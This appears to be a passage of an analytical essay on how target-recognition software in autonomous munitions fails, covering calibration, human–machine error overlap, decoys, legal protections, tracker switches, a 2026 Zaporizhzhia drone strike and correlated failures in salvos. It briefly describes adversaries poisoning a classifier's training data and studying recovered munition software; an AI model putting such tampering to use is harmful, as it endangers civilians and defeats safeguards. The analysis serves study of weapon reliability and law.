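A classifier can assign only the categories its designers gave it. If these are howitzer, lorry and tank, a combine harvester will get one of those labels unless its scores for all three fall below the threshold. Accuracy on those three categories does not show how the classifier will treat harvesters.

Shaya tested a milder version of this problem, in which the network had training images of every vehicle type but not from every angle. When no type had training images from within 45 degrees of the test angle, accuracy was 22.4 per cent. Shaya then added images from the test angle for most types. Accuracy on the remaining types fell to 9.0 per cent, because the network assigned most of their images to the types that had training images from that angle. The network had probably learned to associate the general look of the angle with those types.

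An army has more reason to collect images of enemy vehicles than of local farm machinery. If Shaya's finding also holds for military vehicles, adding images of enemy vehicles taken from a steep angle could make the classifier more likely to mistake a tractor for one of them at that angle. The size of the effect on a real target list is unknown because Shaya's images showed only civilian vehicles, but a manufacturer could easily test for it.

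A cruder error appeared in a military sensor company's promotional video in October 2020. An executive presented a targeting algorithm and boasted that it could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but the video marked a person walking in a parking lot and a tree as identical targets, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. The article doesn't explain why. Perhaps the algorithm was designed for vehicles and had no suitable category for either, or perhaps the software failed at the detection step, before classification. One scene from a demonstration also can't show how often this happened. The mistake was plainly visible, though, and the company evidently either hadn't noticed it or didn't think it mattered.

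In *Known Unknowns* (2021), Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways no one can anticipate, because a battlefield always varies more than the data engineers use to build and test a system. In UNIDIR's press release, he describes the ways these systems fail as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", and regards this as unique to them.

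"Unforeseeable" is too strong for some of these failures. From Shaya's results, a planner can predict that accuracy will fall at an unfamiliar angle, and roughly by how much, but not which vehicle the network will misidentify. Human error is predictable in the same limited way. Holland Michel himself proposes a finer classification of failures, which Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* urges researchers and policymakers to develop. It would separate the problems people know to expect from those they don't, and give policymakers a clearer view of how these systems fail. Soldiers can watch for a mistake that a camera made in testing, such as confusing trees with people, but they have no reason to expect one that hasn't happened yet, such as Popular Science's example of an infrared sensor mistaking a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people.

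The claim that machines are unique in this respect is more convincing when it is about the range of mistakes they can make. The soldiers in Kunar mistook a sickle for a rifle, and most people can see how. It is much harder to predict everything a network might mistake for a howitzer, because that depends on patterns it learned in training, which nobody chose.

### Scores that do not match accuracy

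Setting a confidence threshold makes sense only if the scores are reliable. A classifier is well calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. Of all the objects it scores at 0.9, it should label 90 per cent correctly:

chance that the label is correct, given a score of *s* = *s*

An engineer might set the confidence threshold at 0.9 to keep mistakes below one in ten. But the classifier could mislabel four in ten of the objects that just pass, and the score on the screen would still be 0.9.

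Training tends to make networks overconfident, because it keeps pushing the score of the correct category towards 1 even after the network has learned to label nearly every training image correctly. Engineers can compensate by dividing the raw totals by a constant before applying softmax. Dividing by 2 turns the howitzer's totals of 4, 1 and 0 into 2, 0.5 and 0, and its score drops from 0.94 to 0.74. Engineers choose the constant that makes the scores match the accuracy on a set of test images, but the correction may be wrong in terrain those images don't cover.

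Shaya's terrain test gives an idea of how wrong a classifier's scores could be. Accuracy fell from about 0.97 on familiar terrain to about 0.23 on new terrain. If a classifier is well calibrated, the average score of the labels it chooses equals its accuracy, so the average score would have to fall by the same amount. Shaya's tables include only accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether the scores fell too.

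ARI writes that a targeting algorithm in a new environment will "produce confident outputs that are also wrong". This is plausible given how softmax works, but ARI reports no confidence scores for its example, Maven in Ukraine. An army could test the claim by photographing a few hundred vehicles in the new terrain and comparing the classifier's confidence scores with the correct labels.

People are often badly calibrated too, as the certainty of the strike cell in Kabul shows. But an odd detail can make a person less confident, as the coloured clothes in Uruzgan did for the helicopter pilots. An odd detail changes a classifier's score only if it affects one of the patterns the classifier uses. Designers can add a separate check for unfamiliar images, but they then have to set another threshold for how unfamiliar is too unfamiliar.

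### Whether people and classifiers fail on the same images

Accuracy figures can't show whether machine errors differ in kind from human ones. A crew and a classifier that are each right nine times in ten might stumble over the same images or over completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a direct test that they call error consistency. Two observers label the same images, and the researchers count how often they agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong on the same image. Two accurate observers will agree on most images by chance, so the measure, κ (kappa), corrects for this:

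κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means that the two observers agree no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images.

Suppose a person and a classifier each label 900 of 1,000 images correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent of the images (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1), so the expected agreement is 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 83 per cent, κ is 0.01 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.06. Each has made 100 errors and they share 15, only 5 more than expected by chance. If they agree on 95 per cent, κ is 0.13 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.72, and they share 75 errors.

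The 2020 results suggested a deep difference between people and networks. Geirhos and his co-authors compared ten people with 16 networks on 1,280 images, each combining the shape of one everyday object, such as a car, with the surface texture of another. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second. The average κ was 0.331 between pairs of people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. More accurate networks were no closer to people than AlexNet, which dates from 2012. But the networks closely resembled each other. On a separate set of 160 images that looked like line drawings, two networks with quite different designs had a κ of 0.793.

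Newer models make errors closer to people's, though most still differ from them. Wolff and colleagues used a larger benchmark of distorted images, on which pairs of people had an average κ of 0.43. Three large models scored between 0.26 and 0.31 against people. Blurring the images for OpenCLIP raised its κ from 0.28 to 0.37 without retraining. The researchers suggest that the human eye loses fine detail in a brief glimpse, while a network receives all of it. If so, part of the difference between people and models came from the detail they received rather than how they judged it. *LAION-C* (2025), which tested models on distortions they were unlikely to have met in training, found κ values between 0.15 and 0.45.

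*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of everyday objects. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, but only four of them also matched the level of error agreement between pairs of people (κ = 0.489). The other 30 had a median κ of about 0.38. Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model, came closest to the human pattern of errors.

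The last column of this table applies each κ to the example above, in which both observers make 100 errors in 1,000 images. The experimental observers' accuracies differed from those in the example, so the column is only an aid to interpreting κ.

| Observers | Images | κ | Errors shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two, by chance | Any | 0 | 10 |
| ResNet-50 and people (2020) | Swapped textures | 0.068 | 16 |
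| Pairs of people | Swapped textures | 0.331 | 40 |
| Most similar pair of networks (2020) | Line drawings | 0.793 | 81 |
| OpenCLIP and people (2026) | Distorted images | 0.28 | 35 |
| OpenCLIP with blur and people (2026) | Distorted images | 0.37 | 43 |
| Pairs of people | Distorted images | 0.43 | 49 |
| Pairs of people | Silhouettes | 0.489 | 54 |
| Strongest models and people (2026) | Silhouettes | 0.54–0.59 | 59–63 |

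People also differ a good deal from each other. On the silhouettes, κ between two individuals ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so some pairs agreed less with each other than a typical model did with the group. The table also overstates the progress since 2020, because the older networks were already closer to people on silhouettes than on images with swapped textures.

A low κ can result from a difference in accuracy alone. Suppose one observer is right 95 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. They would agree on 68 per cent of images by chance. Even if the worse observer makes every error the better one makes, they agree on only 75 per cent, so κ cannot exceed 0.07 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.22. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) discusses this dependence on accuracy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes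 that the dependence explains at least part of the gap Geirhos and his colleagues found. It also found that networks agreed with each other about as much as two monkeys did, with a κ of 0.23 against 0.22, which casts some doubt on the striking similarity between networks reported in 2020.

Wolff and colleagues point out that as a classifier's accuracy approaches 100 per cent, its κ with people has to approach 0, because it makes too few errors to share many. Its remaining errors will then mostly look strange to people. A commander might reasonably prefer such a machine to one that makes more mistakes of a familiar kind.

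The overlap between human and machine errors in these experiments varied with the model, the images and their sharpness, which is evidence against a fixed difference in kind. But none of the experiments used aerial or thermal images of vehicles, and the human observers had a fifth of a second to look at each image, while a drone crew may have hours. The models that came closest to people are large commercial ones that run in data centres. A small munition has to use a much smaller network, so its errors are probably more like those of the models that least resembled people.

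### Decoys and altered appearances

An opponent can cause distribution shift on purpose. Decoys imitate the features of a target, and camouflage or altered markings hide or change the features of a real one. Armies used these methods to deceive human observers long before classifiers existed.

People and classifiers are fooled by different things because they rely on different evidence. A person judges an object partly by its purpose and what is happening around it, and may become suspicious of a vehicle that nobody seems to use. A classifier that scores single images uses neither, and instead relies on whatever patterns separated the categories in its training images, some of which mean nothing to people. A change that looks trivial or silly to a person can therefore shift the score substantially.

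Popular Science gives two civilian examples. Researchers stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and a recognition algorithm classified the apple as an iPod. Another team slightly altered a 35 mph speed limit sign, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. Few people would have made the first mistake. A driver might have misread the sign, but would probably have known from the road that 85 mph could not be right.

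ARI argues from cases like these that a person should stay involved, since people can recognise deceptions that algorithms cannot. That is true of the apple, but less so of a decoy built to fool people, which exploits the same expectations that misled the crews in Afghanistan and Iraq. A crew that has heard that enemy armour is nearby will more readily believe that a decoy tank is real, while a classifier with a different sensor might give it a low score, though one decoy can fool both if they rely on the same cues.

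An opponent can also deceive a classifier before the munition leaves the factory. ARI describes how an opponent might tamper with the training data so that the classifier consistently confuses certain objects. Ordinary testing may not reveal this if the test images come from the same corrupted source. ARI presents this as a risk and does not name any weapon to which it has happened.

Accuracy figures are less useful when an opponent is trying to deceive a classifier than when the difficulty is snow or an unfamiliar viewing angle, because the opponent looks for the classifier's weaknesses. Once a deception works, the opponent can keep using it against every munition with the same software. Human crews can warn each other about a decoy the same day, but a classifier keeps making the mistake until engineers update it.

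If a munition dives on a decoy in an empty field, its owner loses only the munition. Bystanders are in more danger if the decoy stands near a house. Camouflage can also put them at risk, because a munition that fails to detect a tank keeps searching.

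## Correct recognition of the wrong target

A munition can recognise an object correctly and still attack something its commander would have spared. The classifier labels an object by its appearance, but whether anyone may attack it also depends on who is using it, the condition of the people inside, who is nearby and what has happened since launch. Because the classifier has made no mistake in these cases, better training images do little to prevent them.

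An operator who selects a weapon's target can consider such facts about that particular object first, but nobody does this for an autonomous weapon. As the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, "It is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user." The ICRC's longer position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), argues that commanders must therefore judge in advance every strike that could occur in the area and period in which the weapon is active.

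### Surrendering and wounded soldiers

International humanitarian law lets fighters attack enemy soldiers, except those who are hors de combat ("out of the fight"). *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British non-profit Article 36, lists these as anyone in their opponent's power, anyone left defenceless by wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness, and anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender.

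Suppose the target category is "enemy soldier" and the classifier relies on uniforms and rifles. A shell then wounds one of the soldiers. He still wears the uniform and his rifle lies beside him, so the classifier's score for him hardly changes. The label is still correct, but the law may now protect him, depending on whether he can still defend himself. A camera rarely shows this. A man lying still in a field may be unconscious, asleep or taking aim, and a thermal camera shows a warm shape in all three cases.

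Surrender is easier to observe because people who surrender want others to see it. A daylight camera can record raised hands or a white cloth, and designers could train a classifier on both. A thermal camera records temperature, so the cloth may not stand out. A soldier may also have his back to the munition because he is surrendering to infantry in front of him. If the munition is searching for tanks, a cloth hanging from a hatch will probably not change the classifier's score, since nothing in its training linked cloth to sparing a tank.

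An operator with live video would often notice raised hands, which are far more obvious than the coloured clothes that prompted the helicopter pilots in Uruzgan to stop firing. But the operator can't see an internal wound any better than the software can, and an operator who suspects a trick may see the hands and fire anyway. The operator also sees nothing once jamming has cut the link and terminal guidance has taken over, so a surrender in those last seconds would go unnoticed with either kind of weapon.

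Ramos argues that people understand such scenes in a way software cannot. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers infer which from behaviour and context. The soldiers in Kunar inferred wrongly, but they were right to ask what the people were doing, and a clearer view of the sickles could have changed their answer. A classifier whose only categories are "armed person" and "unarmed person" cannot register that somebody is cutting grass.

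Additional Protocol I (1977), published in the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), protects a person whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. This rule assumes that somebody is watching the target. If nobody is watching at the moment of the strike, it is hard to say who should have recognised that the person was hors de combat. The ICRC places the duty on the people who plan and launch the attack, who would have to foresee any later surrender. This is one reason it wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

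### Military vehicles in civilian use

Vehicles change status less suddenly than people, but their appearance can be just as misleading. Under international humanitarian law, a warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature, but many other objects become military objectives only through their purpose or use. The ICRC considers these other objects poorly suited to target profiles because their status depends on subtle details of context.

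Armies sell old lorries to farmers and builders, who may not repaint them, so a munition can correctly recognise an army model and still hit a civilian's lorry. Whether the lorry is a lawful target depends on what it is doing now, which a tarpaulin can hide from a camera. An army may also use an armoured carrier as an ambulance, which the law protects. A daylight camera may show the red cross on its roof, but a thermal camera may not, because the paint is often at much the same temperature as the metal around it.

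A munition can correctly identify a vehicle's type without identifying which army owns it. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, and each has captured some of the other's, so a munition that correctly identifies the type of tank could still attack its own side.

Given time, an operator may work out what a vehicle is for. A lorry that has just left an ammunition store, for example, is more likely to be carrying shells than one that has spent the morning at a vegetable market. The operator may also have information that the munition's sensors could not observe, such as a phone call from a local police officer. With only ten seconds of video to go on, the operator is in much the same position as the classifier, and even extra time did not help the strike cell in Kabul.

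### The presumption of civilian status

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. An attacker who doubts whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action must presume that it isn't. By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by the protocol, according to the ICRC.

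The first of the two rules covers all people, but the second covers only objects that are normally civilian, such as a petrol station. It arguably doesn't cover a lorry built for an army, even if a farmer has owned it for ten years. The farmer still has some protection because, as the advocacy group Article 36 points out, attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that their targets are not protected.

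A confidence threshold may look like a way to program the presumption into a weapon, since the munition holds back when the score is low. But the score concerns a different doubt. It measures how well an object fits a category, while the presumption concerns what a person is or how an object is being used. If the weapon attacks everything it labels as an army lorry, two quantities matter:

chance that the target is in military use = chance that the label is correct × share of such lorries in military use

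Suppose a district has 50 lorries of an army model, and civilians own 20 of them. If the label is correct 97 per cent of the time, the chance that a selected lorry is in military use is 0.97 × 0.6, or about 58 per cent. Raising the threshold until the label is always correct brings this only to 60 per cent. The other 40 per cent of strikes would hit correctly labelled lorries that belong to civilians. To do better, planners need a place or time where civilians don't use such lorries, or a person who can find out more about each one.

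Neither article sets a numerical threshold for doubt, so the law doesn't settle whether 60 per cent is too low. It would be hard to claim that a commander who knew the figure had no doubt. A commander who had never asked how many of the lorries were civilian might feel more certain but would have less reason to be.

People sometimes apply the presumption badly. The watchers in Kabul had grounds for doubt about almost everything the driver did, and they resolved each doubt against him. But a person can act on doubts at any point before the strike, whereas with an autonomous weapon somebody has to resolve them before launch, for objects nobody has seen yet.

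### Civilians near a lawful target

A lawful target can be in a place where attacking it would be unlawful. The law prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Lewis's analysis of Afghanistan suggests that human operators also do much of their harm by striking lawful targets with civilians nearby.

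These cases depend partly on how many civilians are within reach of the blast and fragments, and a sensor can observe only some of those people. If the software detects each person standing in the open 90 per cent of the time and four people are near a howitzer, it has a 34 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of missing at least one, assuming the detections are independent. It has almost no chance of detecting a family behind a brick wall.

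The other fact is how much destroying this howitzer would matter today. That depends on the commander's plans and what the enemy's other guns are doing, which the image doesn't show. Designers could set a simple rule, such as aborting if the camera detects anyone within 50 metres. This would prevent some harm, but the munition would abort regardless of how the harm compared with the military advantage, and the rule would protect only people visible to the camera.

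Operators have an advantage here mainly when they know the place. An operator who has watched a farmhouse for a week knows that a family lives there even when nobody is outside, but one who first saw it a minute ago may not. Concentrating on the target also makes it easy to overlook people nearby, like the child in the Kabul compound.

### A scene that changes after launch

Any of these judgements may be correct at launch but no longer hold when the munition strikes, because Article 52 requires a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The ICRC argues that users must allow for every relevant change they could reasonably foresee between launch and strike.

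How much this matters depends on how long the munition stays in the air. Suppose a commander launches when a road is empty of civilians, and a civilian vehicle comes along once every four hours on average. If arrivals are random, then

chance that none has arrived after *t* hours = e^(−*t*/4)

This is 98 per cent for a mission of 320 seconds, about as long as the ALMA demonstration in Sweden, and 11 per cent after nine hours, the advertised endurance of Harpy. Real traffic is less regular than the formula assumes. A road can be empty all night and full of refugees in the morning, so an average over several days is a poor guide.

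The munition's camera will record some changes, such as a bus pulling up beside the target, but this will affect the attack only if the software has a rule about buses. The camera can't detect other changes, such as the start of a ceasefire or the capture of a village by friendly troops who then move into the enemy's old positions. Somebody can radio this news to an operator, but a munition without a communications link can't receive it and will keep searching for the category of target it was given.

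Human crews also attack on wrong or outdated information. The pilots at Nasiriyah relied on a false report, but a correction could have reached them by radio between attacks. An operator's information can be as old as a munition's, but there are more ways to update it.

### When tracking moves to another object

A tracker is software that follows one chosen object from frame to frame in a video. It stores a description of how the object looks, predicts where the object will be in the next frame, searches nearby and selects the best match. Many trackers then update the description, because a lorry looks different from above than from the side.

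This process can switch to a different object when the first one is hidden. Suppose an operator marks a lorry travelling at 15 metres a second, and it passes behind trees for two seconds. In that time it could have stopped or travelled up to 30 metres, so the software has to search that whole stretch of road. A second lorry of the same model appears first and matches the stored description at 0.8, while the original, still half hidden, matches at only 0.4. The tracker selects the second lorry and updates the stored description to match it. A few frames later the match score is back at 0.9, with no sign in the scores that the munition is now following a lorry the operator didn't mark.

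A munition's tracker can switch from the intended lorry to another one, an error that researchers who test trackers on video call an identity switch. A classifier would not catch it, because both vehicles are lorries and the label stays correct. Smoke, dust or two vehicles passing close together can cause the switch. Designers can reduce these errors by having the tracker also follow similar objects nearby, or by having the munition abort when the tracked vehicle no longer matches the original target closely enough, although it will then abandon some attacks on the right vehicle.

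Field evidence about munitions mostly concerns hits. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026. Each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 20 seconds to cover that distance, and the lock could shift to another object in that time. The reported test conditions don't include a second, similar vehicle, which a test for identity switches would need.

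The same article reports a claim by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law that its target-lock module makes hits two to five times as frequent. The claim includes no definition of a hit. If a drone locks on to one vehicle in an enemy convoy and strikes the next, its users would probably count that as a hit, but on a road shared with civilians, the same change of target could destroy a bus.

An operator with a working link might see the marker jump from one lorry to another, but might also miss it, because two identical lorries are easy to confuse on a small screen. People following a vehicle by eye also lose it in traffic. But if jamming has cut the link, which is when armies most need terminal guidance, the operator cannot see the switch at all.

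### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone that had apparently selected its own target killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, based on accounts from Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, told the newspaper that this was the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting had killed civilians. Most international coverage repeats this investigation.

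According to Hindustan Times's account of the findings, operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) identifies them as Molniyas, a Russian type of attack drone. They carried video cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator and transmitted no radio signals. No account describes them waiting over the city, so they may not have loitered in the strict sense, but they reportedly selected a target the same way an autonomous loitering munition does.

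Investigators found that two of the drones contained a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that Nvidia sells to students and developers from $249. Its unencrypted contents included images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack. The Czech public broadcaster ČT24 reported that these were civilian targets, including fuel tanks and petrol stations.

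As the drone approached, its software most likely selected the station's propane tanks, but the drone never reached them. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it failed to get round a building near the station. According to Hindustan Times, it struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that the explosion scattered fragments over the area. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries.

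Reports from that day differ in some details. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026), citing the regional administration, reported that a drone had hit the grounds of a petrol station and damaged cars, with two people dead and nine wounded, including a boy of eight. The accounts are compatible if the wall stood close to the station. The wounded may also include people hurt in other attacks, because Russian drones had been striking petrol stations in the city since the morning.

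The evidence that nobody steered the drone is fairly strong. A drone without an antenna can't receive a pilot's commands by radio. Russia also flies drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, but none of the accounts mentions a cable. In UNIAN's *Плохой знак* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, describes a similar drone that had turned up shortly before, a Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer and had no control antenna.

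The inference that the software selected a target in flight is weaker. The code shows what the software could recognise, but a drone that navigates by terrain images could also fly to a point somebody had set before launch. The claim that the software selected the propane tanks is a further inference, based on the training categories and the drone's course. No account mentions a recording of what the software selected in the drone's last seconds.

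It is also unclear how much of the evidence comes from the drone that killed the three people. Meduza notes that its wreckage does not appear in the New York Times article. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones, and some of the drones in the attack had failed to explode. ČT24 writes that the drone survived in unexpectedly good condition, which is more plausible for one that did not explode. The drones in the group probably carried the same software, but Molniyas are not all alike. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* describes another autonomous Molniya with a different computer board.

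### Whether the strike was a misidentification

People made the most important choices when they picked a petrol station in a city as the destination and they or their engineers trained the software on fuel tanks. These choices were evidently deliberate. Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration, said that day that Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations since the morning, according to Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). A petrol station normally serves civilians, so the attackers had to presume that this one was not contributing to military action unless they knew otherwise. An image of a propane tank can't show who buys the propane. Ukrainian authorities have opened a criminal case for violating the laws and customs of war, combined with intentional killing.

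The software probably played a small part. If the operators had already chosen the station, the software only had to select an object there, such as a tank rather than a pump or a parked car. With a search area this small, an autonomous weapon differs little from one whose operator has designated the station as the target. On this evidence, people decided to strike the station and the machine selected only where to hit it, although Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, told the New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike".

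The drone missed because it failed to fly around the building, and none of the accounts explains why. It may have had no way to detect obstacles, or wind or gunfire may have pushed it off course. Nobody could turn it away after launch. A human pilot with a video link could have hit the same wall, but might also have seen the building or the people beside it in time to turn away.

On the most likely account, the software correctly recognised a propane tank, but the drone hit an apartment building on the way to it. As far as anyone knows, the strike was still an unintended engagement, because the operators had aimed at the station. A more accurate classifier would not have saved the three people who died. If the drone had flown better, it might have reached the propane tanks and killed others, since drivers and staff had been at the city's petrol stations during that day's attacks.

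A false alarm remains possible, in which the software labelled something on or near the wall as a tank and steered the drone straight at it. From the ground, that would have looked much like a failure to get round the building. Only the drone's video or a record of its scores could show which happened, and the explosion may have destroyed both.

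## One fault repeated across many munitions

A single munition that misidentifies its target can carry out at most one mistaken strike. But the drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia flew in a group of about six, and larger groups are an obvious use for cheap munitions. If every munition in a group runs the same software, conditions that cause one to misidentify a target may cause the rest to do the same. This is a correlated failure, in which the same error occurs in many weapons because of a shared cause.

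### Why copies fail together

The factory loads the same trained network into every munition of a given model, so they all give the same image the same score. The munitions also share the confidence threshold and the rules for ranking targets, and in a single operation they usually share the target category and the map. A fault in any of these is present before launch in every munition that shares it.

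The fault does harm only when something in the scene triggers it. A hundred munitions searching one snow-covered valley within the same hour pass over much the same ground from much the same height, so whatever triggers the fault in one will probably trigger it in many. If an army uses the same hundred one at a time over a year, in different places, they still share the software, but the scenes vary more, so a trigger for one is less likely to affect the others.

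Software faults of this kind have disabled whole groups of crewed aircraft. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) recounts how eight American F-22 fighters lost their navigation, their fuel subsystems and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007. The crossing was foreseeable, but testing had not revealed how the software would respond to it. Flying eight aircraft instead of one gave no protection because they all ran the same code and met the same condition.

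An opponent can also trigger the fault deliberately. A weakness found in one copy is present in all of them, and the opponent can wait to exploit it until a battle in which it matters. Munitions that fail to explode make such weaknesses easier to find. Investigators were able to read the unencrypted software in the drones from Zaporizhzhia, and an army that recovered such a computer could study the classifier at leisure.

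Because the munitions run copies of the same software, a single update can repair every one not yet launched, but it can also introduce a new fault into all of them overnight.

### Damage potential

The best-known analysis of this risk, Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), separates the probability that a system fails from its damage potential, the harm it could do before a person can correct it. Damage potential depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the failure lasts. A car that fails for ten seconds can do far more harm than a toaster that fails for as long. For a weapon, the harm also depends on how fast it attacks, how far it can travel and how much ammunition it carries.

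Suppose a reusable drone with six missiles starts to misidentify targets and makes one wrong strike every 20 minutes. If its operators notice and stop it after an hour, it will have made three. If they can't reach it, it makes six and then runs out of missiles. A single-use munition with the same fault makes one wrong strike at most, however long the fault lasts.

Scharre compares four anti-radar weapons, assuming they all have the same seeker and the same flaw. A crew fires the HARM, an American missile, at a known or likely radar. The missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours by Scharre's figure (the manufacturer now advertises nine), so it has many more chances to find a wrong target, but it can still hit only one target. The other two weapons are hypothetical reusable drones.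 One requires a person to approve each target, so its operators could stop after the first bad strike. The other attacks without approval and could continue until it ran out of missiles.

A salvo removes much of the protection that comes from single use. After a wrong strike, a commander can hold back the Harpies still on the ground but may be unable to recall those already in the air. Fifty munitions in flight with a shared fault can do about as much damage as one autonomous drone with fifty missiles. Scharre therefore asks armies to assess the total damage that all weapons of one type operating at once could do. Staggered launches reduce this total by keeping fewer munitions in the air at a time.

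He also argues that people are less prone to mass failure because they behave differently from one another. One soldier's mistake can kill many, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. This argument is persuasive for soldiers spread along a front, who each see something different, but weaker for people who share a false report, as the pilots at Nasiriyah did.

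### A salvo of 100 munitions

Suppose a commander launches 100 munitions and each has a 2 per cent chance of striking something it shouldn't. With *n* munitions and an error probability of *p*, the average number of wrong strikes is *np*, or 2 here. If the errors are independent, the variance (a measure of spread around that average) is *np*(1 − *p*) = 1.96, and the standard deviation is its square root, 1.4. About 95 per cent of such salvos would then produce four wrong strikes or fewer.

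Now let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two munitions. It is 0 if one munition's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 if they always err together. Each pair of munitions adds to the spread in proportion to ρ, and the variance becomes

variance = *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.3, the bracket is 1 + 99 × 0.3, or 30.7. The variance rises to about 60 and the standard deviation to about 7.8. For a salvo of ten munitions, the bracket is 3.7, so correlation multiplies the variance by more in larger salvos.

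If the cause is fully shared, ρ is 1, so there are no wrong strikes 98 per cent of the time and 100 wrong strikes the other 2 per cent.

The formula gives the spread but not the chance of each outcome. The middle column of the table assumes that a salvo's errors have a fully shared cause on 30 per cent of missions and are independent on the rest, which is one way to produce ρ = 0.3.

| | Independent errors | ρ = 0.3 | Fully shared cause |
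|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong strikes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 7.8 | 14 |
| Chance of no wrong strikes | 13% | 39% | 98% |
| Chance of ten or more | 0.003% | 0.6% | 2% |

The average is the same in all three cases, but ρ still matters to a commander who launches hundreds of salvos, because errors can do more harm together than spread out. An army that can replace two vehicles a day may lose a battle if its own munitions destroy 100 of them in an hour, and 100 wrong strikes across a border could widen a war when two might not.

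A fully shared cause also produces a misleading record. After 20 salvos, or 2,000 munitions, there is still a 67 per cent chance that nobody has seen a wrong strike. Independent errors at the same rate would have caused about 40 wrong strikes by then, and people would have begun to question the system.

### Errors that separately trained models share

An army might try to lower ρ by mixing munitions that run different software. How much this helps depends on whether separately built systems make different mistakes.

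Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested this on images from a driving simulator. They measured the share of objects that every detector got wrong, including reported objects that weren't there. One model alone got 19.4 per cent wrong. Adding a second, different model cut the share that both got wrong to 9.6 per cent, and with five different models the share that all got wrong was 4.4 per cent. But if five models had each erred 19.4 per cent of the time independently, all five would have been wrong on only 0.03 per cent.

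The overlap in errors also depended on which models were paired. Two models from the YOLO family, a widely used series of fast detectors, were both wrong on about 15 per cent of objects, compared with about 7 per cent for the most dissimilar pairs.

In the same experiment, one model also ran on several cameras, a rough stand-in for munitions in a salvo that share a model. With a second camera 30 centimetres to the side, the model got 15.5 per cent of objects wrong in both views. With five cameras spread over 1.2 metres, it got only 9.7 per cent wrong in every view, so even a small change of position changes some of the errors.

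The correlation between errors, estimated roughly from these shares, is about 0.75 for one model on two neighbouring cameras, 0.7 for two YOLO models and between 0.2 and 0.3 for the most dissimilar pairs. By that estimate, the ρ of 0.3 in the salvo example is closer to what an army might get from munitions running different software than from munitions running copies of the same software. But the detectors all viewed the same street at the same moment. Munitions spread over a district would encounter different objects, which should lower the correlation. The errors also include missed detections, and a munition that fails to detect a target doesn't strike anything.

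Training networks on different images may reduce their shared errors more than giving them different designs. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared a standard network with one of the same design trained on images with altered textures. The two generally shared fewer errors than networks of different designs trained on the same images, although the difference was small for silhouettes. A proposed explanation is that any sufficiently flexible network will find the same shortcuts in the same images. The training method seems to matter less. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) found that networks trained without labels made errors on the same images as networks trained with them. An army that buys munitions from two manufacturers may therefore get less variety than it expects if both manufacturers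 train on the same collection of vehicle images.

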